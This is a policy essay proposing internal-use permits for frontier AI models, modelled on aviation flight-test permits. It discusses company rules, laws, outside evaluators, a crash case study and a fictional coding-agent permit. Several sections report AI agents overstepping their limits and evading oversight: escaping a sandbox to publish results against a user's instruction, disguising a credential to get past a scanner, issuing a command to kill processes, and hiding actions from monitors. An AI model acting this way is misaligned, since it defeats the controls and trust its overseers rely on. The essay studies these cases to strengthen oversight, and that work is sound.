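Under their own policies, AI companies let their leaders decide on internal use, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group advised the company's leaders, who made the decision, and a board committee oversaw the process. Google DeepMind said in September 2025 that it would extend its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models with certain levels of ability in AI research. These arrangements resemble the FAA's rule on senior approvers, but no outside agency checks the process.

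A dispute about Mythos Preview shows how hard it is to hold a company to rules it wrote for itself. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required periodic risk reports. Anthropic also had to discuss how a new model changed the analysis if it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model, or if it determined that a model in internal use posed "significant risks above and beyond" those of its public models. In the second case, it had 30 days from the determination to publish the discussion. The policy classified any internal model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research as posing such risks.

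Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026 and published its risk discussion on 7 April, when it announced the model. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that this was probably too late under the rule for public deployment. Several large companies had already been using the model for weeks as launch partners. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it had also extended access to more than 40 other organisations, and its system card cited the public-deployment rule as a reason for publishing. The writer could see no principled reason to count access for these organisations as public deployment but not access for the launch partners.

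The 30-day rule is harder to apply. If Anthropic had determined by 8 March that the model posed significant additional risk, the discussion would have been late. But the policy set no deadline for that determination, so the company could use a model for weeks before the 30 days began. Anthropic described the overall risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models". That could be a significant increase over a small risk, or a risk too small to be significant. When the writer consulted Claude Opus 4.6, it answered that the rule had probably applied, but the writer found the case unclear.

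Readers also disagreed about the public-deployment charge. One replied that "public deployment" naturally means that the public can use the model, which they could not, and that the passage in the system card might have been an editing mistake. Another complained that Anthropic tended to imply a commitment and later say it had never promised anything so strong. Anthropic did not reply in the discussion. On 2 April, it had published version 3.1 of the policy, under which it compares an internal model's risks with those of models in an earlier risk report instead of those of its public models. That was too late to affect the earliest possible deadline of 25 March.

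The charge of a clear violation seems unproven, because both rules depend on words that the policy did not define. The timing is a more serious problem for a permit. If a company may start using a model before deciding whether it needs special treatment, the company can put off deciding for as long as the answer would be inconvenient. A permit avoids this because the company cannot use the model until someone has decided. The permit would also need definitions precise enough for two reviewers with no stake in the result to agree on whether a rule applies.

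### What the law requires

California and New York have laws that directly address internal use, and the European Union's AI Act probably covers much of it. None of these laws requires a developer to get official approval before its staff use a frontier model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines these laws and a federal bill as they stood in January 2026, and finds three gaps: it is unclear which uses the law covers, checks cannot keep up with changing models, and regulators lack independent information.

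California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover internal use in nearly identical terms. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must review those assessments before they deploy a frontier model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", so a company could run one hundred copies of a checkpoint for a month and maintain that this was still testing. California's law has been in force since the start of 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

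The European position depends on several provisions of the AI Act. The Act covers a system that a company puts into service "for own use", and a recital in its explanatory preamble treats a general-purpose model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into such a system. The Act exempts systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think that using a model to speed up commercial AI development should not qualify for this exemption, but note that important boundaries remain untested. The federal bill, introduced in September 2025, would prohibit deployment without compliance, but it defines deployment as giving access to people outside the developer, so the prohibition could not stop purely internal use.

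The second gap concerns changes to a model after its assessment. Kwon and Casper describe the two state laws as requiring quarterly summaries of internal-use risks, but California's lets a developer propose another reasonable schedule in writing. In either state, developers set their own criteria for which modifications need a new disclosure. A company could fine-tune a model every day in February and describe each change as too small to report, even if the model could do much more by March. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, handles this better on paper because it lists access to additional tools and greater computing power during use as reasons to update a model report. However, it still relies on the provider to judge whether the change is material.

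The third gap is the hardest for officials to close, since a model that stays inside a company attracts no reviews or customer complaints. California and New York receive confidential summaries without the underlying test data and have no mechanism for checking them. Officials in New York will learn from its registration requirement which developers to watch, but not which models those developers use internally. California protects certain employees who report safety concerns, a protection Kwon and Casper did not find in New York's act. In Europe, providers must submit the Code's detailed model reports when they place a model on the market. For a model that remains internal, officials would mainly see a high-level description of the company's safety process.

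The state laws require a developer to do parts of what an application for an internal-use permit would involve, assessing the risk and describing its safeguards, but the developer can begin once it is satisfied with its own assessment, without anyone else's approval. Kwon and Casper suggest basing legal duties on what a system does, for example whether the organisation relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. The classes of use in a permit would apply the same principle. Kwon and Casper add that such tests depend on reports that officials can't easily verify. A limit on the total computing power used to run a model would be simpler to check but would reflect the risk less accurately.

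California has also tried to act after the harm. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The suit alleges that the company created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

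No court has tested the allegations, but the investigation before the suit illustrates how little an authority may learn without a right to inspect. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Under the European aviation rule, a company that refused an investigation would lose its permit without the authority having to win a lawsuit first.

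### The promised outside evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Such access addresses a weakness in tests at release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and an outsider cannot test these procedures by sending the model questions.

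Anthropic has gone further on access. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. The choice of Accenture is harder to defend on independence, because Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation directly and the two companies already run a joint business group, as reported in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

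OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November, each with a narrower task. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

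Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the pilot did not meet chief executive Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. The access restrictions support his conclusion. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluations yet exist, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

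Reports that employees are nervous make this restriction more important. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two also said that colleagues were afraid to speak. Such fear would be a problem whatever the reason for the dismissals, because an evaluator needs staff who are willing to say where the problems are.

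The companies and evaluators have also disagreed over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* quotes two people as saying that, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over full reports. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI cannot request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

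These are useful protections, but the announced work consists of assessments and reports, and the company appears to keep the decision to use a model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with a regulator's power to veto the next step, and each strengthens the other. An evaluator without a veto has to rely largely on publication for influence, so disputes over redactions matter a great deal. A regulator could read the confidential evidence and refuse a permit without publishing any of it.

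### Choosing an approver for each use

The table compares the options for an internal-use permit.

| | Company approves alone | Outside body approves every permit | Company approves under an earned privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours or days | Probably weeks, at least at first | Hours or days within the privilege, longer outside it |
| Expertise | Close knowledge of the model | Depends on hiring specialists and seeing the evidence | The company's knowledge, with outside checks on its methods |
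| Independence | Weak, even with a separate safety team | Strong if the company neither chooses nor pays the approver | Depends on protected approvers and an authority willing to withdraw the privilege |
| Secrecy | Sensitive material stays inside | Outsiders need detailed access for every application | Outsiders inspect the process, copies of permits and selected cases |

Speed is the best argument against requiring outside approval for every permit. Anthropic took 24 hours to review Mythos Preview, while OpenAI's assessors have between six weeks and several months for a single project. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the assessors, who are doing research rather than checking a finished application. Even so, a developer that produces a new checkpoint every few days can't wait a month for each one. If the rules made it wait, employees might use the new checkpoint under an older permit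 and describe it as a minor change.

Secrecy is a weaker objection to outside approval than companies sometimes suggest. Kwon and Casper point out that US nuclear inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and drug companies give the regulator detailed trial protocols before and during testing. Outside access creates some risk that model weights or training methods will leak, but an approver rarely needs their own copy of the weights and can inspect most of the evidence on the developer's premises.

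Carpenter and Ezell identify a more basic difficulty. Drug approval works partly because the regulator can identify the product and see that a firm is testing it, and because the likely harms are fairly well known. Any drug under study in the United States must have investigational new drug status, so the regulator knows about it before human trials start. But a frontier model keeps changing, and outsiders can't see a test inside a data centre. A permit would help the authority identify the model by naming an exact checkpoint and configuration. For the authority to know about testing, developers would have to tell it when a new model becomes usable, whether or not they have applied for a permit.

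Earned delegation seems the best arrangement for most routine uses. Someone outside the project could approve employee chat, or coding in repositories that engineers can restore, and send the authority a copy of the approval before the run starts. The authority would inspect a sample and could halt any trial. An outside approver should decide applications where limits on use cannot contain the worst harm, such as those for work on the next model, write access to live systems, or cybersecurity tests with the safeguards off. These would be a minority of applications, so the delay would matter less and the approver could spend longer on each.

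No authority yet exists to grant the permit. An independent evaluator could fill part of the role if developers signed contracts letting it suspend a trial, which they could do now. But a company that disliked the evaluator's decisions could let the contract expire and choose another evaluator. A law could prevent that. It could also restrict a developer's external releases until the developer shows that its internal use complies, a penalty that Kwon and Casper list. This would give the authority some power over models that may never leave the company, but only if the developer has something else it wants to sell.

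## Widening, changing and withdrawing permission

An approver decides whether to grant a flight permit using the evidence available before the flights, and each flight adds to that evidence. Some flights show that the aircraft can safely go faster or higher, and others show that the first approval was too generous. A permit therefore needs rules for widening, changing and ending permission. An AI developer would use these rules far more often than an aircraft manufacturer does, because the developer may replace a model checkpoint within days.

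### Small steps towards dangerous conditions

Test pilots approach a dangerous condition through a series of easier ones, a method called build-up. The US Naval Test Pilot School's manual, quoted in NTSB's *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012), describes it as "proceeding from the known to the unknown in an incremental, methodical pattern". For example, to find the speed at which a wing begins to vibrate dangerously, a crew flies a little faster on each run. Before the next run, engineers compare the measured vibration with their prediction. If the vibration is growing faster than they predicted, they stop the test, even though nothing has broken.

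The FAA's order on flight-test risk recommends giving the crew predictions for each test and updating them with flight data where possible. The team should also decide beforehand which results will end the test and who will call a halt. During the flights, any member of the ground or flight crew can stop the test if they think the risk of continuing is unacceptable.

The FAA also widens its part in a test programme in stages. A type inspection authorisation, which is separate from the experimental certificate, allows the agency's staff to take part in test flights and the manufacturer to collect official certification data. Boeing received the first authorisation for its 787 airliner on 11 February 2010, to collect data on flutter, a vibration that can destroy a wing or tail (Boeing, 2010). The FAA expanded the authorisation on 20 April, after Boeing had shown that the aircraft was ready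 at a variety of speeds, altitudes and configurations. By then the test fleet had flown more than 500 hours.

Boeing's 777-9 is going through the same process in five phases. The Air Current, a trade publication, reported that the FAA cleared the first part of phase four on 17 March 2026, and Aviation Week reported that the second part followed in early June. In July, Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026) listed the fifth phase as still outstanding, along with the authorisations for tests of long flights far from a diversion airport. By then, the fleet had flown more than 4,800 hours and completed half of the planned certification testing.

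An AI developer could divide an agent's permit into similar stages and make a prediction for each. Suppose the company expects the agent to attempt a forbidden action in no more than one of its first 200 short runs, but it does so in five. The company should stop there, even if the network gateway blocked all five attempts, because its understanding of the agent was wrong. Widening one limit at a time would also help. If engineers double the length of a run and add a new tool in the same week, they will struggle to tell which change caused a new problem.

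### Missed warnings at Gulfstream

Build-up protects a crew only if the team takes unexpected results seriously. On 2 April 2011, a Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed at Roswell, New Mexico, during a take-off test with one engine reduced to idle. Both pilots and both flight test engineers aboard died. The NTSB found that the crew had operated the aircraft in accordance with its experimental certificate.

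The right wing stalled, meaning that it met the air at too steep an angle and lost much of its lift. Gulfstream had predicted that the wing would stall at 13.1 degrees near the ground and had set the warning for 12.3. It stalled at 11.2 degrees, so the pilots had no warning beforehand.

The same wing had stalled on two earlier test flights, and both times the aircraft rolled without a command from the pilot. After the first event, in November 2010, the team decided that the pilot had raised the nose too far and repeated the test immediately. Gulfstream then required pilots to have recent practice or to fly an easier version of the test first. These were sensible precautions against pilot error, but they left the wrong stall estimate in place.

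After the second event, in March 2011, the pilots at first suspected a stall. One of them later discussed the data with the engineer leading the tests. The angle had reached only about 11.5 degrees, well below the predicted stall, so the two blamed a sideways disturbance made worse because a stabilising system was switched off. But the prediction was wrong, and they had used it to dismiss evidence of the error.

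The team was also struggling to hit a target speed. Gulfstream had guaranteed that the G650 could take off within 6,000 feet, which required the aircraft to pass a height of 35 feet at a certain speed, but it kept going too fast. Instead of finding the cause, the team experimented with how the pilot raised the nose. On the day of the accident, every completed take-off exceeded the target by 4 to 12 knots. Gulfstream later recalculated the speed for the final test and found that the target had been 15 knots too low.

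The schedule discouraged a longer investigation. Gulfstream wanted certification by the third quarter of 2011, and its application window closed on 28 September. The NTSB found that the company lacked adequate control gates, points at which a manager confirms that earlier work is complete before the next stage begins. Gulfstream therefore went ahead with the take-off tests before anyone had checked the planned speeds against the results of an earlier series. Two days before the crash, the FAA's Atlanta office refused to let Gulfstream split another approval in two to save time, and criticised the schedule as overly aggressive.

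Gulfstream accepted full responsibility for the accident but denied that schedule pressure had contributed. It conceded that its ambitious schedule might have made people reluctant to challenge assumptions or draw attention to odd behaviour. That is close to what the NTSB concluded, so the two seem to disagree mostly about whether to call this schedule pressure.

The FAA had little direct role in these flights because Gulfstream was still doing its own development testing. The experimental certificate set sensible limits, but it gave no one outside the company control over whether to continue after a warning. An internal-use permit could close this gap by ending the current stage when a result falls outside the prediction. Someone outside the project would then have to accept an explanation before work continued, and that explanation should pass a test. Gulfstream adopted part of this after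 the accident, when it decided to stop testing if it could not immediately identify and correct the cause of abnormal behaviour.

### Reporting events that caused no harm

Gulfstream had no formal system for reporting safety events during test flights. The director of flight test heard about the second of the two rolls only a few days before the crash, and the vice president in charge of the G650 programme had not heard about either.

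The FAA's order now deals with this through reports of "safety significant events". The agency's own flight-test crews must submit them, and it strongly encourages companies with an accepted risk process to do the same. These events include accidents, any event that exposed more risk than the team had assessed and approved, and any unexpected event that could have become unsafe. A report can restart the risk assessment. The FAA removes details that identify the person or company before sharing the lessons, and it does not share proprietary data outside the agency.

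The comparison with the approved level of risk would be useful for AI agents. A gateway may block thousands of harmless connections a day, such as programs checking for updates, and a separate report on each would make the important ones hard to find. A company could instead report any new kind of attempt, and any known kind that occurs more often than the application predicted. Removing names might also encourage employees at AI companies to report, given the fears about speaking to evaluators at OpenAI. But it would hide less than it does in aviation, because frontier developers are so few that readers could often guess which company was involved.

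People outside the company need a different kind of report, one that tells them when a password has been stolen or a system damaged so that they can replace the password or inspect the system. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents. A permit could set a deadline for such notices, which should go out before the company has finished investigating why the agent acted as it did.

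### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) gives an unusually full account of widening, stopping and restarting internal use of an unreleased model. OpenAI designed the general-purpose model to work alone for very long periods. About two months before publishing this account, the company announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

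When the company first opened the model to limited, monitored internal use, it saw failures that its existing evaluations had not caught. In one case, a user had told the model to post its results only to an internal channel, but the model instead followed the instructions of the public coding contest it was working on, which called for a public submission. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment, got out and published the results. Earlier models had given up when they met the same barrier. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model disguised the credential, telling the user what it was doing.

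The model needed an hour to escape, which shows a limit of build-up. Any number of half-hour runs might have ended without an escape, and a company that counted only escapes would have concluded that longer runs were safe. Counting attempts as well would probably have given it a warning, since the model often kept looking for a way around a barrier.

OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures it had seen. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that checks the whole run as it develops, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. OpenAI also gave users better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

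The company then replayed a small set of the earlier cases with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the model's misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed low in severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards and was adjusting the monitor to interrupt users less often.

The sequence is close to what a permit would require, but two of the decisions look too lenient by flight-test standards. The first is the low severity rating OpenAI gave to one of the misses, a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command timed out before it took effect, but nobody had planned the time-out as a precaution. An FAA flight-test team would have rated the command by the damage it could have done, and reported the event. The second is to let the user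 dismiss the monitor's alarm. The user knows the task best but also wants it finished, so a permit should send at least the serious alarms to someone else.

The replay is also limited as evidence. OpenAI notes that the model might not repeat the same action, partly because the company could not reconstruct each environment perfectly. And although replaying known cases can show that a repair works on them, it can't show how the model will behave when it encounters a new kind of barrier.

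OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer should combine tests before deployment with limited, monitored use and the ability to pause. Its case supports the claim that developers discover problems during use that they miss in tests. But the public submission happened during an internal evaluation, so the case does not show that ordinary work was the only way to find these failures. Longer and more varied tests in a sealed environment might have revealed the same persistence.

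### The objection to repeated patching

Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the account, but he thought the company had restored access without solving the central problem, which was that the model would break its restrictions to finish a task. He thought the new monitor mostly caught such attempts and did little to reduce the model's tendency to make them. He accepted monitoring as one layer of defence, but he expected more capable models to find routes that nobody had thought to monitor.

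He also doubts that forgotten instructions explain much. The second failure supports him, because the model openly described what it was doing as a way around the scanner. A better memory for instructions would help less with a model that knowingly works around an obstacle than with one that has lost track of a rule.

Mowshowitz suggests that a company in this position may need to treat the whole training run as a failure and start again, because further corrections could teach the model to hide its misconduct. He admits that this currently looks like an unreasonably high bar. A developer would lose months of work, and the next model might have the same fault if nobody had found the cause.

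OpenAI could answer that it did more than patch, because it retrained the model and found that improving on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in use. But it gave no figures for how often the model attempted forbidden actions before and after the changes. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better-behaved model, which would still help if the monitor failed, and how much came from a better monitor.

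A permit could make this measurable. The company would keep some of the recorded failures out of training, then test the repaired model on them in a sealed environment with the blocking safeguards switched off, counting attempts as well as successes. If the model still made about as many attempts as before the repair, the approver could allow short, isolated runs but refuse longer ones. A second serious failure from the same cause could end the permit for that model, even if the company offered another patch. Gulfstream's changes to its take-off technique show why such a rule may be needed, because each adjustment seemed reasonable to a team that had not questioned the target speed.

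### OpenAI's August and September pauses

OpenAI paused work on its models twice more that summer. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, it announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

The September pause is closer to suspending a permit because it also covered internal use. A research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services. With these, they could escape, move between systems and reach the live internet.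 OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. On 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models.

Searching for weaknesses was a much better test than replaying the September incident would have been, because the testers looked for routes that no model had yet used. OpenAI also said that its testers found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. That does not rule out a route that takes effort, and OpenAI's long-running model had already kept trying for an hour.

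On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported further flaws found during a pilot review earlier in the year (also described in The Straits Times). Agents could have used one flaw to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

In FAA certification tests, the approved level of risk determines who must review a halted test before it can resume. An internal-use permit could copy this rule and require an outsider to check the repairs whenever a model escapes to the internet. The check might add a few days to an 11-day pause. That delay would matter to a company in a race, but it is modest compared with the risk of restarting with repairs that only the people who made them have tested.

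### Changes, renewal and expiry

Under European rule 21.A.713, an approved change to the flight conditions requires a new permit only if it affects what is written on the existing one. According to EASA's guidance, a new application needs evidence only about the change.

A similar distinction would help a developer whose checkpoints change every few days. If the permit itself named the checkpoint, the developer would need a new permit for each change. The developer could instead put the purpose, the systems the model can reach and the maximum run length in the permit, and name the checkpoint in the attached conditions. Replacing the checkpoint would still require approval, but a smaller one than a new permit.

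| Change | What it may invalidate | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Tests of the model's behaviour | Approve the new checkpoint after a fixed set of tests if it belongs to a training plan in the application; otherwise require a new permit |
| New tool | The list of what the agent can reach or damage | Approve a read-only tool as a change; require a new permit for write access or a new system |
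| Longer runs | Evidence from shorter runs, and the time allowed for human review | Move to the next planned stage if the results match the predictions; require a new permit beyond the last stage |
| Weaker safeguards | The argument that barriers would contain an agent that ignored its instructions | Require a new permit before the change |

Under the European rule, evidence need cover only the change. Applying this rule to further training is risky, because a model that learns to write better code may also become more persistent when something blocks it. The fixed tests therefore have to cover far more than coding.

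Small changes can also add up. Suppose a company accepts each new checkpoint if it attempts forbidden actions at most 10 per cent more often than the previous one. After 20 checkpoints, which would take less than three weeks if the company saves one each day, the rate could be almost seven times the original even though every checkpoint passed. The company should therefore compare each checkpoint with the one the approver originally reviewed.

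Adjustments to a monitor need the same care. OpenAI's attempt to reduce unnecessary interruptions was reasonable, since people who receive too many false alarms stop reading them. But a monitor that interrupts less often may also miss more misconduct. Before using the new settings, staff could run the monitor on recorded misconduct and check that it still catches as much. If it catches less, the new settings would weaken a safeguard, whatever the reason for the adjustment.

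The FAA's order lets test crews change a test on the day, for example because of the weather, but only if the change stays within the approved risk plan, does not increase the risk, and every crew member agrees. An agent's supervisor could similarly reorder tasks or replace one with another of the same kind, but could not add a repository to finish a job.

Most European permits to fly last at most 12 months. Under the rule in the eCFR, US certificates for research, compliance, crew training and market surveys last up to three years, up from one year before the 2025 amendment, and the FAA can set a shorter period. Either term would be far too long for a model that the company may replace next week. An internal-use permit could expire after a few weeks or a set number of tasks, whichever came first. If the login system enforces the expiry, the permission ends even when a busy manager puts off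 stopping an agent.

EASA treats renewal as a change, so the holder has to obtain approval again. A developer seeking renewal could submit its event reports and compare what happened with what it had predicted. A change in the team running the agent should require a new permit instead. European permits are generally not transferable because the approval is based partly on declarations specific to the applicant, whereas US airworthiness certificates pass to a new owner with the aircraft. The European approach suits AI agents better, since their safety depends heavily on the people who supervise them and the systems around them.

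### Withdrawing permission from a working agent

Once an authority has revoked a flight permit, the aircraft stays on the ground unless someone breaks the law. An AI agent, however, may have passwords, unfinished jobs and code in daily use when its permission ends, and cancelling the permit would not remove them. The application should therefore include a withdrawal plan that the company has tested before the agent starts work.

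To withdraw permission, staff should first block new runs and halt every copy of the agent, including any helpers it has started. They should then cancel its credentials on the systems that accept them, because a search for copies of them may miss some. OpenAI's long-running model had disguised a credential so that a scanner would not recognise it. Staff should also look for accounts and access keys that the agent created for itself. If credentials expired after an hour, any that staff missed would soon stop working.

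Jobs that an agent started, such as a program scheduled to run every night or a week-long experiment on another machine, can continue after the agent has stopped. If every job carried the permit's number, the company could find them all and cancel them together. Some jobs would be dangerous to stop halfway, such as moving a customer database to a new system. Similarly, an authority that revoked a flight permit while the aircraft was in the air would still want the pilot to land it. For such jobs, the plan should name an employee who can finish or reverse the work without the agent.

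Before anyone deletes the agent's files, staff should copy its records and the state of the machines it used, so that investigators can find the cause of the failure and engineers can replay it. The company should also keep the checkpoint, in isolation, for the same reasons.

Merged code is harder to withdraw because other people build on it. If an agent has contributed to a repository for six weeks, removing all its changes at once could break working software. The company could label each change with the permit number when accepting it, and review the most sensitive changes first, starting with code that controls access, monitors other models or prepares training data. The permit could also cap the amount of agent-written code in use at what the engineers could review again within, say, a week. Without a cap, the company might be able to stop the agent but have no practical way to check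 the code it had already contributed.

Withdrawing permission cannot undo everything an agent has done. OpenAI quickly closed the submission that its model had made to the public coding contest, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The method was useful and apparently harmless. If the agent had published a customer's data or a working attack, the company could only have warned the people affected. A similar problem arises inside the company when a successor model has learned from an agent's output. The withdrawal plan should specify whether the developer would retrain such a model from an earlier checkpoint, because that will be much harder to decide honestly once the training has taken several months.

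The FAA requires its flight-test offices to rehearse their accident response plans at a desk once a year. For an AI agent, a live rehearsal before each new stage would be more useful. Engineers could start harmless jobs on several machines, give the order to withdraw permission, and check what was still running an hour later.

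## A worked permit for an internal coding agent

The rules for purpose, limits, evidence, approval and withdrawal are easier to judge in a completed permit. This example is entirely fictional. Fennmoor, a company with 2,000 engineers, wants them to use a coding agent that runs on F4-0817, a checkpoint that has not passed the release gate. A session is one task, from the user's request until the agent stops. In stage 1, 25 trained users would run 40 sessions each, or about 100 a day for ten working days. In stage 2, the whole company would use the agent, at 20,000 sessions a day.

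### The completed permit

The permit follows Form 18B, EASA's form for the approval of flight conditions. The table merges some of the form's 13 blocks and leaves out others that only identify the paperwork. It adds a prediction, stop rules, a withdrawal plan and an expiry date, which don't have separate blocks on the form.

| Field | Fennmoor's entry |
|---|---|
| Applicant | The developer tools group, whose head is responsible for keeping to the permit |
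| Serial number | The hash of F4-0817's weights |
| Purpose | To find out how often reviewers accept the agent's code changes without correction, in 1,000 sessions. Nobody may use the output to train, grade or monitor another model |
| Configuration | F4-0817 with version 12 of its instructions, five listed tools, the network gateway and the live monitor. Software checks all of these before each session |
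| Substantiation | Security staff tried 300 times to reach forbidden addresses, and the gateway blocked every attempt. The monitor caught 45 of 50 known bad cases. Engineers restored both repositories from backup in 35 minutes. A list names the release tests that the checkpoint has not yet taken |
| Conditions | 25 named users, copies of two repositories, at most four hours a session and 20 copies of the agent at once. The gateway allows connections only to the repository server. A second engineer reviews every change before it enters live code |
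| Prediction | The agent will attempt a forbidden action in no more than five sessions |
| Stop rules | Any user may stop a session. All copies halt if the monitor fails, if a sixth session contains a forbidden attempt, or after one serious event. An event is serious if the agent reaches anything outside its list, uses a password nobody gave it, or hides its actions, whether or not harm follows |
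| Withdrawal plan | Halt all copies, cancel their passwords, keep the records and review merged code again. Staff rehearsed this before the first session |
| Statement | The signatory knows of nothing that would make this use unsafe under the conditions, even if the agent ignored its instructions |
| Approval | An approver outside the group, for stage 1 only. An outside evaluator receives a copy before the first session and must approve stage 2 |
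| Expiry | After 1,000 sessions or 21 days, whichever comes first |

The statement entry differs most from the aviation original. On EASA's form, the signatory declares that the aircraft has "no features and characteristics making it unsafe for the intended operation" under the listed conditions. No engineer could honestly sign that about a model, because nobody knows all of a model's characteristics. Fennmoor's statement instead relies on the barriers around the agent, which its staff have tested.

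The definition of a serious event also matters because it determines which sessions count as clean. In one of the misses OpenAI rated low in severity, its long-running model connected to its user's other machines without good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter other employees' machines. Fennmoor could record such a session as clean if it used that rating, but under the permit's definition the session would halt the trial.

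### What 1,000 clean sessions can support

Suppose stage 1 ends without a serious event. If every session has the same chance p of a serious event, and the sessions are independent, the chance of n clean sessions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run that long would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3/n

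because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

After 1,000 clean sessions, the limit is 0.3 per cent. At 20,000 sessions a day, that rate would mean 60 serious events every day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, warns that the rule can overstate the frequency of an unseen side effect. But an approver cannot assume that the rate is so low. If one session in 1,000 ended in a serious event, stage 1 would still have a 37 per cent chance of finishing clean, and stage 2 would then produce about 20 events a day.

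Fennmoor wants to expect fewer than one serious event a week at stage 2, when it would run 140,000 sessions a week. For 3/n to be below 1/140,000, the company needs about 420,000 clean sessions. It could collect them in 21 days at stage 2 volume, but it needs them before stage 2 begins. At stage 1's pace of 100 sessions per working day, collecting them would take about 16 years.

Aircraft and cars present the same difficulty. By the same formula, if nothing goes wrong in the 50 flight hours required before a sales demonstration, this shows only that the rate of serious failures is no more than about 6 per cent an hour. Strigini (2021), in slides on self-driving cars, cites a calculation by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND that a company would need 275 million miles of test driving to show with 95 per cent confidence that a car causes no more than about one death per 100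 million miles. Driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, 100 cars would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

### From 25 users to the whole company

Fennmoor could widen use in intermediate stages. If each new stage contains as many sessions as all the earlier ones together, the 3/n limit allows at most three expected events in that stage, however large n is. If Fennmoor doubled its cumulative total of sessions every week, up to the company-wide maximum of 140,000 sessions a week, it would pass 420,000 in a little over nine weeks. The limit would allow 60 events on the first day if Fennmoor instead went directly to stage 2.

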